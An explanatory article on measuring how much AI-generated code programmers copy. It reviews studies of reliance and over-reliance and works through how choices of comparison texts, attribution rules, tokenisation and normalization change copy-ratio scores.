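# Measuring how much AI-generated code users copy, and whether copying shows over-reliance

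## What copying, reliance and over-reliance mean

A copy ratio measures how much of the code an AI assistant produced matches the code a programmer ended up with. Researchers use these ratios to study how people program with assistants like ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Claude. The ratio compares the AI output, which is the code the assistant showed to the user or wrote into the user's files, with the final code, which is what the user submitted or committed to the project's history at the end of the task. The user-side share is the length of the matching code divided by the length of the final code. The output-side share is the length of the matching code divided by the length of the AI output. The two shares can differ widely. For example, a programmer who takes ten lines from a hundred-line answer and adds nothing has a user-side share of 100% and an output-side share of 10%.

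Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for a function that removes duplicates from a sorted list. The assistant returns fifteen lines, and the programmer submits fourteen, twelve of which match the assistant's. The share of matching lines would be the same whether the programmer pasted the answer and tidied it up, already had most of the function in mind (there are only so many sensible ways to write it), or read the answer, understood it and typed out their own version.

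In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers up to ten minutes to solve a JavaScript problem alone. They then showed each programmer a solution from ChatGPT 4, which the programmer could use in full, in part or not at all before submitting again. Li and colleagues treated the similarity between the AI's solution and the second submission as the degree of "adoption". They included the solo attempt because, in pilot runs without it, many participants copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the problem.

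### How AI code gets into a file

AI-generated code gets into a programmer's files by three routes. With inline completion, the assistant suggests text at the cursor as the programmer types, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke. With a chat assistant, the answer appears in a separate panel or browser window, and the programmer pastes or retypes whatever they want from it. A coding agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, edits the files itself. People mix these routes. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) let 40 freelance developers choose their own tools for a programming task, and the developers chose tools ranging from chat assistants to coding agents.

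What a matching line shows depends on how the code reached the file. A line from a chat answer is there because somebody put it there, but logs may not show where it came from, since retyping leaves no paste event and a paste does not carry its source with it. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, had detailed logs from JetBrains code editors but could still only count pastes with no preceding copy inside the editor, which include both chat answers and snippets from websites. An agent puts code in the file by default, so a match shows only that nobody removed it. The user may have reviewed the code carefully or never opened the file.

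### Four claims that a copy ratio might support

A high ratio might be evidence that the user copied text, that the AI influenced the result, that the user relied on the AI, or that the user over-relied on it. Each claim after the first requires evidence that the previous one did not.

A match between a user's code and the AI output shows copying only if coincidence does not explain it. Short functions with one obvious solution look alike whoever writes them, so the match has to exceed the baseline overlap, which is the match expected between the AI output and code from people who never saw it. A record of the paste, where one exists, is more direct evidence.

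Influence means any difference that the AI output made to the final code. A copying ratio can overstate influence, because a programmer may paste a loop they would have typed anyway. It can also understate influence, because a programmer may read the answer, abandon their own approach and implement the AI's idea in code that hardly matches the AI's. Li and colleagues acknowledge a smaller version of this problem in their similarity measures, which don't detect when a participant picks up the AI's naming style or its way of dividing a program into functions. Establishing influence requires knowing or estimating what the user would have written without the assistant.

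Li and colleagues had part of that, because they kept the solo attempts. Only seven of the 173 programmers left their code unchanged after seeing the AI's solution, from which they conclude that the other 95.95% "were influenced by the AI-generated solution". That conclusion seems premature, because the second round also gave everyone more time and another go at the test cases, and some people would presumably have changed something without seeing the AI's code. The experiment had no group that revised unaided to show how many, since it varied only whether the AI's code came with comments. The seven may also have been influenced, because seeing a solution similar to their own would have been a good reason to stop editing.

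Reliance is the extent to which a user lets the AI do work, or make choices, that the user would otherwise have done or made. For choices there is a formal definition. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, write *a* for the person's final decision, *y*ᴬᴵ for the AI's recommendation and *y*ᴴ for what the person would have decided alone. The level of reliance is then

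γ = Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ],

the probability that the person goes with the AI in those cases where the two disagree. Where they agree, reliance has no defined value. If the programmer with the sorted list would have produced the same function unaided, the twelve matching lines carry no information about reliance in this sense.

That leaves out the work, though. A developer who could have written two hundred lines but has the assistant write them has handed over that work, even if every line is the one they would have chosen. Padmakumar and colleagues start from this observation and consider a user who asks the tool to solve a whole task more reliant than one who splits the task up, asks for pieces and verifies each step, even when the two finish with similar code. The final code doesn't show which way a user worked, so a claim about reliance needs evidence of the process.

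Over-reliance is reliance beyond what the AI's quality or the user's goals justify. Showing it requires evidence that the reliance was unjustified, such as that the AI output was wrong or that the user was supposed to be learning to write such functions. Li and colleagues checked that all of their AI solutions passed the tests, so nobody in their experiment could have accepted a faulty one. A participant who pasted the whole solution may have made a good decision, since the experiment offered a bonus for high-quality code.

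Copying and over-reliance are correlated in some data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Frequent copying and pasting was one of several habits of participants whose submissions contained more of the planted errors, along with skipping the task description and repeatedly returning to the chatbot. None of the tasks involved programming. The main difference from a copy ratio alone is that Liu and colleagues knew which parts of the answers were false.

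### Over-reliance as accepting wrong advice

The usual definition of over-reliance comes from research on people who make decisions with AI advice. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, describes it as users accepting incorrect AI outputs. Under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (2024) calls reliance appropriate when users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction between over-reliance and under-reliance to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, which used the terms "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. All of these terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. A person can distrust an assistant and still use its code to meet a deadline.

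Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a developer who accepts suggested code that contains a security vulnerability, despite having the expertise to act differently. Their definition also includes delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable, which covers the student who hands in flawless AI code and learns nothing.

Studies differ in how strictly they define over-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores each decision by whether the participant followed the advice and whether the advice was correct, so following wrong advice always counts as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has participants answer alone, see the advice and answer again, and counts over-reliance only when someone gives up a right answer for wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applies the same condition to teams answering quiz questions. A programmer who copies AI code with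 the same bug as their own draft would be over-relying under the first definition but not under the stricter one.

Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance case by case. Some teams of a human and an AI do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the human should have followed the AI more. Yet most of the loss in such experiments comes from cases where the human accepted wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance, so the same people appear to rely both too little and too much. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing a person's level of reliance, γ, with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. The person over-relies if their γ is higher. Under this definition, one accepted bug is weak evidence of over-reliance, because a programmer who sensibly follows an assistant that is nearly always right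 will sometimes accept a mistake.

Researchers have not settled on definitions of copying, reliance or over-reliance. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) went through 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. They describe the concepts in use as still fragmented.

### Why accept-or-reject measures fit code poorly

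Most of this research follows what psychologists call the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor", here an AI, and decides what to do with it. When the advice is a single label, such as "this defendant will be re-arrested" or "this statement is true", the simplest measure is agreement, or how often the final answer matches the AI's. Agreement does not distinguish people who took the advice from people who already had the same answer. Ibrahim and colleagues recount that researchers therefore turned to two other measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's.

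Using suggested code can't be scored as a single decision, the way accepting a label can. A programmer may keep the structure of a suggested function, replace its error handling and delete the last third, then ask for a revision and keep half of that. Programmers may also later remove or change code they accepted. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a finding that developers later deleted 18.16% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 6.62%. Over many turns, it also becomes hard to say whose idea a given line was, because the user's second request builds on the assistant's first answer.

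Researchers can account for partial acceptance by using more categories or by measuring how much of the AI's output users keep. Padmakumar and colleagues take the first approach, sorting each use of AI output into direct reuse, adaptation, pushing back (questioning or debugging it) and rejection. For the second, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Copy ratios also measure the amount kept, so they can record that a user kept 40% of a function. But they still measure agreement, and so have the problem that led researchers to the switch fraction. Without the user's own first attempt, a copy ratio cannot show whether the user took the AI's advice or would have reached the same solution alone.

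### Why researchers do not simply ask

Many studies ask programmers how much they rely on AI, which is much easier than measuring how much they copy. Li and colleagues built their similarity measure as an alternative to surveys, some of which had asked only how likely people were to use a language model in the next six months. In their data, neither fear nor acceptance of AI code generators predicted how similar the final code was to the AI's. This is a reason not to infer behavior from attitudes, but it is weaker evidence against self-reports in general, because nobody asked participants how much they had copied.

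Sergeyuk and colleagues analyzed two years of activity logs from 800 developers, half of whom used an AI assistant. The AI users' monthly count of deletions grew by about 102 every month, compared with 7.6 for the others. In a separate survey of 62 developers, half said that AI had not changed how often they edited their code. The survey and the logs covered different people, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Sergeyuk and colleagues also cite a trial in which AI tools made developers 19% slower, contrary to the developers' own estimates.

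The clearest comparison between how people describe their chatbot use and what their records show is about personal questions. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to rank the ways they used chatbots for such questions, then analysed their donated chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use, and people tended to underestimate how often they asked the AI to judge or decide for them. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because participants interpreted the categories differently from how the sorting software applied them, but 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis described their use accurately.

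There is a good case for measuring what people do, but a given record of behaviour may not measure reliance. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. A copy ratio has construct validity as a measure of reliance if it rises when people rely more on the AI and stays steady when their reliance does not change.

Padmakumar and colleagues ran such a test, giving half of their 40 developers one hour and the other half four. They expected time pressure to make people rely on tools, which earlier research supports well. Self-reported mental load hardly differed between the groups (3.63 against 3.56). The fraction of code attributed to the AI was about three times as high in the one-hour group (0.152 against 0.052), but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

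## Choosing which AI output to compare with which final code

A copy ratio compares two texts, but a programming session usually produces many more. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (Rahe and Maalej, 2025), 37 students were given an exercise and access to a monitored chatbot. The 23 who used the chatbot sent it about seven prompts each, and participants made about 13 attempts at the first of the two problems. A researcher with such data has to choose which attempt to treat as the final code and which answer as the AI output.

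Rahe and Maalej looked at every attempt. When a student had consulted the chatbot since the previous attempt, 54.3% of the new attempts repeated generated code without changing what it did. But only 8.8% of the chatbot's solutions to the first problem were correct, so many of those copies must have failed the tests and been replaced. A ratio calculated from every attempt therefore measures how often students tried the AI's code. Measuring how much of it they handed in requires a ratio calculated from the last attempt.

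### The records a comparison needs

A full analysis needs every prompt and AI output with timestamps, the paste and acceptance events, the user's draft from before the AI helped, and the final code. Few studies have all of this, and each missing item makes some analyses impossible.

Researchers can compare AI output with final code only if they have the output. In *Analysis of Student-LLM Interaction in a Software Engineering Project*, Agrawal, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) followed 126 students who worked in teams for 13 weeks with ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The students linked the ChatGPT code in their projects to the conversations it came from, so the researchers could compare the generated code with the final code. Copilot's completions came with no conversation, so the researchers left them out of that comparison. For Copilot, they had only the students' own ratings of how much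 they had changed the code.

Without the text of the final code, a researcher can count events but cannot calculate a ratio. The logs that Sergeyuk and colleagues analyzed have this limit because they record how many characters a developer types but not which ones, according to JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026).

Prompts and timestamps show whether the assistant or the programmer supplied the code first. A programmer who finishes a function and then asks the assistant to review it will often get the same function back. Without timestamps, the assistant's answer looks like the source of the function, and without the prompt, researchers can't see that the programmer supplied it.

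The final code can also be compared with the student's draft from before the AI helped. Rahe and Maalej used the student's previous attempt. When the chatbot had generated code between two attempts, the later attempt was closer to the generated code than to the previous attempt in 62% of cases. Comparing the two similarities is more informative than measuring similarity to the AI code alone, because the small range of possible solutions raises both. But the previous attempt may itself contain AI code. The first attempt would be a better baseline, since no student in this experiment began by submitting a generated solution.

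*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reanalyzed RealHumanEval, a public dataset with 243 records of programmers using autocomplete or chat. The dataset includes 589 accepted suggestions and the text that users copied from the chat, but its snapshots of the code itself are 15 to 45 seconds apart. If a programmer accepted a suggestion and typed a few lines between snapshots, researchers cannot tell the two apart by comparing the snapshots. Davalos and Zhang therefore classed the whole interval as containing AI code.

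### Last, closest, pooled or earliest output

For many conversations, the choice of output makes little difference because they contain only one response. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) describes 587,568 conversations, of which 81% have one prompt and one response and 3% have ten or more turns. But a single response can contain several snippets, and the collection averages about three per conversation. One task can also spread over several conversations.

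The simplest choice is the last output before the user submits. This works badly when that output covers only a small part of the program. Suppose a programmer pastes a 60-line program from the first answer, then asks why it prints a blank line and receives a two-line fix. Measured against the last output, the user-side share (the fraction of the final code that matches the AI output) is about 3%, even though the programmer copied the whole program.

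Choosing the closest output avoids this. Agrawal and colleagues took the segment of ChatGPT code with the highest average similarity to the team's repository and used that as the reference. The trouble is that taking a maximum favors users with more outputs to choose from. If the final code has similarity *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ to each of *k* outputs, the score is

*M*ₖ = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ),

and another output can raise this number but never lower it. Imagine a programmer who ignores every answer, so that all similarity is coincidence, and suppose each similarity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. The expected maximum is 0.2 + 0.4 × *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 0.40 for someone who asked once, 0.50 for someone who asked three times and 0.56 for someone who asked nine times, although none of them copied anything. Answers within one conversation resemble each other, so the real inflation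 is probably smaller, but it goes in the same direction. A study that uses the closest output and then reports that frequent prompters copy more has partly built that result into its measure.

Agrawal and colleagues found that similarity rose from one project milestone to the next. They suggest that students came to depend more on ChatGPT and also wrote better prompts. The repositories were presumably growing too, which may also have raised similarity by giving each segment of AI code more code to match.

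Pooling means counting a passage of the final code as matched if it appears in any output. This suits a programmer who takes a third of a function from each of three answers, because the user-side share is 100% against the pool but only 33% against the closest output. Pooling also gives frequent prompters more chances to match. However, each unused answer lowers the output-side share by adding to the denominator. If someone requests five different drafts of equal length and uses one of them whole, their output-side share is 20%.

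*Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) manually compares all the code in each student's chat history with the Python file they submitted, and classifies 84.4% of submissions as near-verbatim copies with at most cosmetic edits or minor refactoring.

The remaining option is to credit each passage to the earliest output that contains it. On its own, this gives the same total as pooling the outputs, but it also links each passage to a specific output and its prompt, so researchers can check whether the user wrote the passage first.

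### When the assistant returns the user's own code

Suppose a programmer writes a 40-line function, pastes it into a chat and asks for help with a bug. The assistant returns the function with one line corrected, and the programmer pastes it all back into the file. All 40 lines of the final code now match the AI output, though the assistant wrote only one. Any of the four choices above will count this reverse copying of the user's own work as the AI's work.

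This is probably common, because people often ask assistants to repair code. In Rahe and Maalej's experiment, requests to fix a solution that did not work were the most frequent kind of prompt. They also logged copying from the exercise to the chatbot and back.

Code that appears in a prompt should be attributed to whoever produced it first, the student or the chatbot. Ignoring all code in prompts would also discard chatbot code that students had pasted back in, since many of their requests concerned code the chatbot had written a few minutes earlier.

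### The attribution rule in the incentives study

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, devised a rule that takes this order into account. They ran two writing experiments, one in which 200 people wrote short stories and one in which 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of the participants could use a chatbot. Jo and Raghavan promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. For everyone with the chatbot, they calculated the share of the final text that came from it word for word:

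1. Take every run of *n* consecutive tokens in the final text. Such a run is an *n*-gram, and the tokens here are roughly words. Jo and Raghavan used *n* = 10 for the stories and *n* = 3 for the much shorter pitches.
2. Search for each *n*-gram in all of the chatbot's answers. If no answer contains it, it does not count as AI text.
3. If one or more answers contain it, find the earliest.
4. Check the prompt that produced that answer. If the *n*-gram is already there, the user wrote it first and it does not count as AI text. Otherwise it does.
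5. Divide the number of *n*-grams that count as AI text by the total number of *n*-grams.

Under this rule, most of the 40-line function counts as the programmer's, because the prompt already contained it. Code that the chatbot wrote first still counts as AI text after the user sends it back for repair, because it appeared in an answer before it appeared in a prompt.

The main text of the paper counts *n*-grams, as above, but its appendix divides the number of AI-attributable tokens by the total number of tokens. The two methods can give very different scores. If a writer copies a long answer and changes every eleventh word, only one 10-gram in eleven is unchanged, so counting 10-grams gives about 9%. But ten of every eleven tokens are in an unchanged 10-gram, so counting tokens gives about 91%. Anyone who reuses the rule should say which version they mean.

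Among pitch writers with the chatbot, the median share was 0.67 for those rewarded for originality and 0.87 for those rewarded for quality. Jo and Raghavan also tried other values of *n*, and a version that compares the meaning of whole sentences to catch paraphrases. The resulting scores correlated at 0.89 or higher in both experiments, so the choice hardly affects which participants score high or low. The shares themselves may still be too high, because some matches with *n* = 3 may be coincidence. Every participant had the same list of product features, so a phrase from it like "5x optical zoom" could count as AI text whenever it appeared in the chatbot's output but not in the prompt.

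### Adapting the rule to code

Jo and Raghavan built their rule for prose, where ten identical words in a row are rarely a coincidence. In code, runs of that length often match by coincidence. For example, the loop header `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` has 14 tokens, counting punctuation and operators, and many programmers have typed it without help. A rule for code should therefore require longer runs or correct for coincidental matches.

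One advantage of short runs is that they limit the credit for a small fix. If the assistant corrects a single token in a pasted function, up to ten 10-grams contain the new token and none is in the prompt, so it gets credit for up to ten *n*-grams. With *n* = 30, it would get credit for up to thirty.

The meaning of "prompt" also has to widen. An assistant inside a code editor typically receives part of the open file along with the user's request, and a coding agent reads files for itself. Step 4 should search everything the model received, or the user's existing code will count as the AI's whenever the model repeats it. (Agents also edit files directly, which calls for attribution line by line.)

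In a longer conversation, checking only the latest prompt for the user's own code is not enough. A programmer might paste a function, receive an explanation in words, and then write "now add logging". The function first appears in the assistant's second answer but isn't in the second prompt, so checking only that prompt would count all of it as AI text. Searching every prompt sent before that answer solves this. Searching earlier snapshots of the user's file also helps, because the user may have written a passage before the assistant did and never sent it.

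The rule still counts code from an assistant outside the log as the student's own, for example when a student gets a function from ChatGPT on a phone and pastes it into the monitored chat. Jo and Raghavan made such copying difficult by blocking pastes from other windows and ending a session after five attempts to leave the full-screen page. These restrictions are easier to justify for a 20-minute story-writing task than for programming, where people normally look things up.

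### What to remove before comparing

Some code appears in both the AI output and the final code without having been copied from the AI. Suppose a course supplies 30 lines of starter code, a student adds 20 original lines, and the assistant's answer repeats the starter code with a different solution. The student's file matches the answer on 30 of 50 lines, a user-side share of 60%, even if the student never looked at the answer. Removing the starter code from both texts reduces the share to zero.

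| Material | Why it distorts the ratio | What removing it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Starter code | Both texts contain it because the course or project supplied it | Losing the changes that the user or the AI made to it |
| Function signatures (names and parameters) | The task often dictates them | Losing a design choice, if the task left them open |
| Imports | Programs that use the same library need nearly the same lines | Losing evidence that the user adopted the AI's unusual choice of library |
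| Comments | Users may delete or rewrite them without touching the code | Losing distinctive wording, which is good evidence of copying |
| Lockfiles (lists of exact package versions) | A package manager writes them, often at great length | Hiding a dependency that the AI introduced |
| Other generated files | A tool produces them from other files | Discarding handwritten code, if someone has edited the file or the filter misidentifies it |

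The safest way to remove starter code is to subtract the exact original. *PasteTrace* (2025) describes a plagiarism detector for introductory courses that has a convenient way to keep that original. When its editor opens an untracked file, it logs the file's initial state as the first edit.

Rahe and Maalej kept only the body of the function that the exercise asked for, standardized the spacing and deleted line comments. This suits an exercise with one empty method to fill in. In a larger project, keeping only one function body would discard helper functions, which may be the part that the user took from the AI.

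The hardest choice is whether to count comments. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues recorded ten programmers using Amazon's inline completion tool and checked which inserted lines reached the submitted files. On the first set of tasks, 38% of comment lines and 39% of code lines did. On the third set, 88% of comment lines and 65% of code lines did. Participants sometimes used comments as instructions to the tool and deleted them afterwards, so a missing comment doesn't necessarily mean they rejected anything. Comments made up only about a sixth of the inserted lines on the third set, so leaving them out would lower the retained share from 68% to about 65%. Reporting the ratio both with and without comments takes little extra work.

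### What paste events add

A paste event shows that a block of text was inserted all at once, which is not visible in the final code. Such insertions were unusual before AI assistants. Davalos and Zhang examined 1,331 keystroke recordings from a 2019 programming course and found that only 0.2% contained an insertion longer than 100 characters.

Fowles, Falor and colleagues (2026), in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, estimated AI use from pastes, without logging students' interactions with AI. They compared an introductory course that prohibited AI in 2024 with the 2025 course, which allowed it but required students to explain their code in an interview. Pasted characters made up a significantly larger share of the input in 2025, which Fowles and colleagues take as evidence of more AI use. They are probably right, but students who broke the rule in 2024 had a reason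 to retype the AI's code, while students in 2025 could paste it openly. Part of the increase may therefore reflect AI use that retyping had hidden in 2024.

Many pastes have nothing to do with AI. Davalos and Zhang list harmless causes of a sudden block of text, including drafting in another editor, dictation and pasting an instructor's template. Sergeyuk and colleagues found that pastes from outside the editor grew by about one a month among users of JetBrains' assistant and by 0.4 a month among non-users. Some of the non-users may have been pasting from ChatGPT in a browser, so the second figure isn't a reliable baseline for pasting without AI.

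How well a researcher can tell AI-generated code from code pasted from elsewhere depends on the design of the log. *CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the plug-in that recorded the CodeWhisperer sessions. The plug-in logs an "Insertion" both when someone accepts a suggestion of more than three characters and when someone pastes from outside the editor, so a Stack Overflow snippet and an AI completion produce the same kind of event. Javahar and colleagues inferred an outside source when a paste followed a switch to another window.

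Basha and colleagues also used the log to label each line of the final code as AI-generated, AI-modified or user-written, according to its similarity to inserted lines. For three developers, the average shares were 68%, 7% and 25%. They report a precision of 77% (the share of labels that were right) and a recall of 41.5% (the share of true cases found). Those two figures can hardly both describe the AI-generated lines. If 77% of the lines labelled AI-generated were labelled correctly, those correct lines made up about 52% of the code. If they were only 41.5% of all the AI-generated lines, AI would have generated 126% of the code, which is impossible. The precision and recall are presumably averages over the labels or the developers, and they give little reason to trust the 68% figure.

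PasteTrace uses invisible characters to trace where pasted code came from. When a student copies code inside its editor, the editor adds characters to the copied text that identify the original project. Pasted text without these marks must come from outside the editor. A study that runs its own chat window could mark the assistant's answers in the same way.

Paste logs don't record retyping, and when Javahar and colleagues watched screen recordings, they needed a separate category for people who typed out something similar to the suggestion by hand. Comparing the AI output with the final code catches this if the typed version is close enough. It also shows whether pasted code was later changed or removed. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports that developers at Google edited the pasted text straight afterwards in 72% of cases. Of 238 passages that programmers in RealHumanEval copied from the chat,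 Davalos and Zhang count 81.1% as discarded by the end of the task, though some of these may never have been pasted.

If the log stores pasted text, a researcher can compare it with the AI outputs as it was before the user edited it. A copied snippet should match its source almost exactly, so a coincidental match is less likely, and later snapshots show how much of the snippet the user kept. A long paste that matches no logged output probably came from a website, another file or an assistant that the researchers did not log. If the user retypes code from an unlogged assistant, neither the paste log nor a comparison with logged outputs will reveal the copying, and the code will count as the user's own.

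## Tokenising code and calculating overlap ratios

After choosing the two texts, a researcher has to split them into units and decide which units match. The score can depend more on these decisions than on what the user did. Suppose an exercise asks for a Python function `sum_even(nums)` that adds up the even numbers in a list. An assistant produces this output, A:

```
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
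    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Programmer P pastes A and renames `total` to `s` throughout. Programmer Q has no AI and writes a shorter version:

```
def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)
```

P copied the whole function and Q copied nothing, so a useful copy ratio should score P far above Q.

### Characters, words, tokens and lines

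A lexer, the first stage of a compiler or interpreter, splits code into names, keywords, numbers, operators and punctuation marks. The first line of A has six lexer tokens (`def`, `sum_even`, `(`, `nums`, `)` and `:`), and the whole function has 26, ignoring newlines and indentation. Q's version has 21. Spacing makes no difference to a lexer, so `x+1` and `x + 1` both have three tokens.

Splitting at whitespace is easier to program, but the resulting units depend on how the code is spaced. A has only 20 whitespace-separated words, because `sum_even(nums):` counts as one. The condition `n % 2 == 0:` is five words, but the same condition typed as `n%2==0:` is one word that matches none of them. An automatic formatter could therefore create or remove matches without changing what the program does.

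Comparing code by characters doesn't require a lexer, which helps with unfinished code that a lexer might reject. It also gives long names more weight. P's rename changes 3 of A's 26 tokens (12%) but 15 of its 64 non-space characters (23%). Single characters are too common for a match to mean much, so character measures usually compare runs of characters. One such measure, ChrF, averages over runs of one to six characters, according to *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024).

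Language models have their own tokens, called subwords, which are fragments that occur often in the training text. Subwords are convenient because every model comes with a tokenizer, but they make a poor unit for copy ratios. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of a call to `.factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot changes the split to `.` and ` factorial`. The two splits have no subword in common, although a lexer treats the two programs as identical. A ratio in subwords also depends on which tokenizer the researcher picks, because even models from the same family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 4, often share less than half of their vocabulary. Some settings also merge whole phrases. In an illustration in *CodeBPE* (2023), the most permissive tokenizer treats `for i in range` as a single token.

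One advantage of subwords is that they can give partial credit when a user changes part of a name. A researcher can get the same effect without a language model by splitting names at underscores and capital letters, so that both parts still match when a user changes `total_even` to `even_total`. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* (2019) discusses this kind of splitting for other purposes.

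Whole lines are the easiest unit to explain, but one edit anywhere in a line removes the whole line from the count. P renamed one variable, which changed three of the six lines. In *A Comparison of Code Similarity Analysers*, Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Clark distinguish pervasive modifications, which may affect a whole program, from local ones, which stay within one method. Renaming every variable in a file with an editor command is a pervasive modification, and it could change almost every line of code that the user otherwise copied in full.

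### Measures that ignore order

The simplest measures treat each text as a collection of tokens in no particular order. Set Jaccard counts each distinct token once. If *S*(A) and *S*(F) are the sets of distinct tokens in the AI output A and the final code F, then

*J* = |*S*(A) ∩ *S*(F)| / |*S*(A) ∪ *S*(F)|,

the number of distinct tokens in both texts divided by the number in either. A and P's version each have 18 distinct tokens and share 17 of them, so there are 19 in total (the two left over are `total` and `s`) and *J* = 17/19 = 0.89. Q's version has 16, of which A contains all but `sum`, so *J* = 15/19 = 0.79.

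Multiset overlap takes repetition into account. If token *t* occurs *a*(*t*) times in A and *f*(*t*) times in F, the number of matches is

*M* = Σₜ min(*a*(*t*), *f*(*t*)).

Taking the smaller count, which machine translation researchers call clipping, keeps a repeated token from counting more often than it appears in the other text. Dividing *M* by the number of tokens in F gives the user-side share, and dividing it by the number in A gives the output-side share. All of P's tokens match except the three occurrences of `s`, so its user-side share is 23/26 = 0.88. Q's only unmatched tokens are `sum` and one extra pair of brackets, so its user-side share is 18/21 = 0.86.

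| Measure | P, who copied | Q, who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Set Jaccard, lexer tokens | 17/19 = 0.89 | 15/19 = 0.79 |
| User-side share, lexer tokens | 23/26 = 0.88 | 18/21 = 0.86 |
| User-side share, whitespace-separated words | 17/20 = 0.85 | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| User-side share, exact lines | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The token measures barely separate P from Q, and exact lines don't separate them at all. Almost any short solution to this exercise has to loop over `nums` and test for even numbers with `% 2 == 0`, so it will use most of the same tokens as A. The gap is slightly wider for words only because A has `nums:` where Q has `nums`, which count as different words.

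P and Q tie on exact lines because Q's one matching line is the function signature, which the exercise dictated. Removing the signature from both texts leaves P with two matching lines out of five and Q with none out of one. This does little to separate them on the token measure, which falls to 17/20 = 0.85 for P and 12/15 = 0.80 for Q.

Counting tokens without regard to order is fast, so it suits searches of very large collections. *SourcererCC* (2015) describes a tool for finding duplicated code, or clones, that represents each block of code as a "bag" of tokens with their frequencies. Calculating a copy ratio is harder than finding similar blocks, whoever wrote them, because it requires distinguishing a copy from an independent solution to the same task.

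*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an early study, followed 69 learners aged 10 to 17, of whom 33 could use OpenAI's Codex model for part of a three-week Python course. Its "AI-generated code ratio" compares the tokens in each line of a submission with the generated code using a Jaccard score, then averages the scores over the lines. On tasks where learners used Codex, the ratio averaged 63%, and they submitted its code unmodified in 49% of those tasks. If each unmodified submission scored 100%, the others averaged only about 27%, so few individual submissions would have scored close to 63%.

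Averaging by line improves on exact matching by giving partial credit for edited lines, but it still scores P and Q almost the same. If each line is paired with the most similar line of A and scored by set Jaccard on lexer tokens, P gets 0.72 and Q gets 0.71. The signature again makes up half of Q's submission and scores 1.0.

### What normalization hides

Normalization means removing or replacing details before the comparison so that unimportant differences don't prevent a match. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) describes the four types researchers use to classify code clones. Type-1 clones are identical apart from spacing, layout and comments. Type-2 clones may also have different names and literals (numbers and strings written directly in the code). Type-3 clones have added, removed or altered statements, and Type-4 clones do the same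 job with dissimilar code. P's function is a Type-2 clone of A, and Q's is probably Type-4.

Ignoring whitespace is usually harmless, but indentation affects what Python code does. If a user indents `return total` into the loop, the function stops after the first number. The 26 tokens and their order stay the same, so the code still matches A perfectly even though it is now wrong.

Python's standard tokenizer can preserve this information because it produces special tokens for the ends of lines and of indented blocks (*Learning and Evaluating Contextual Embedding of Source Code*, 2020). Including these, and the tokens for the start of a block, adds 12 tokens to A. However, they match in nearly any pair of Python programs, and they raise P's user-side share to 35/38 = 0.92 and Q's to 22/25 = 0.88. A count that ignores order would still miss the misplaced `return`, because moving it changes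 the special tokens' positions but not their number.

Removing comments can hide distinctive wording, and replacing every literal with the same placeholder can hide a correction. If the exercise had asked for odd numbers and A had tested for even ones by mistake, a user could fix it by changing `== 0` to `== 1`. This one-token edit shows that the user checked the code, but normalization hides it.

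The choice of how to treat names matters most. Replacing every name with the same placeholder undoes P's rename and raises the user-side share to 26/26 = 1.0. Q's share also rises, to 19/21 = 0.90, because `sum` now matches one of A's other names. However, this also makes `total += n` and `n += total` identical. Numbering the placeholders by first appearance keeps the two statements distinct, but then adding a variable near the top of the file changes the number of every name after it.

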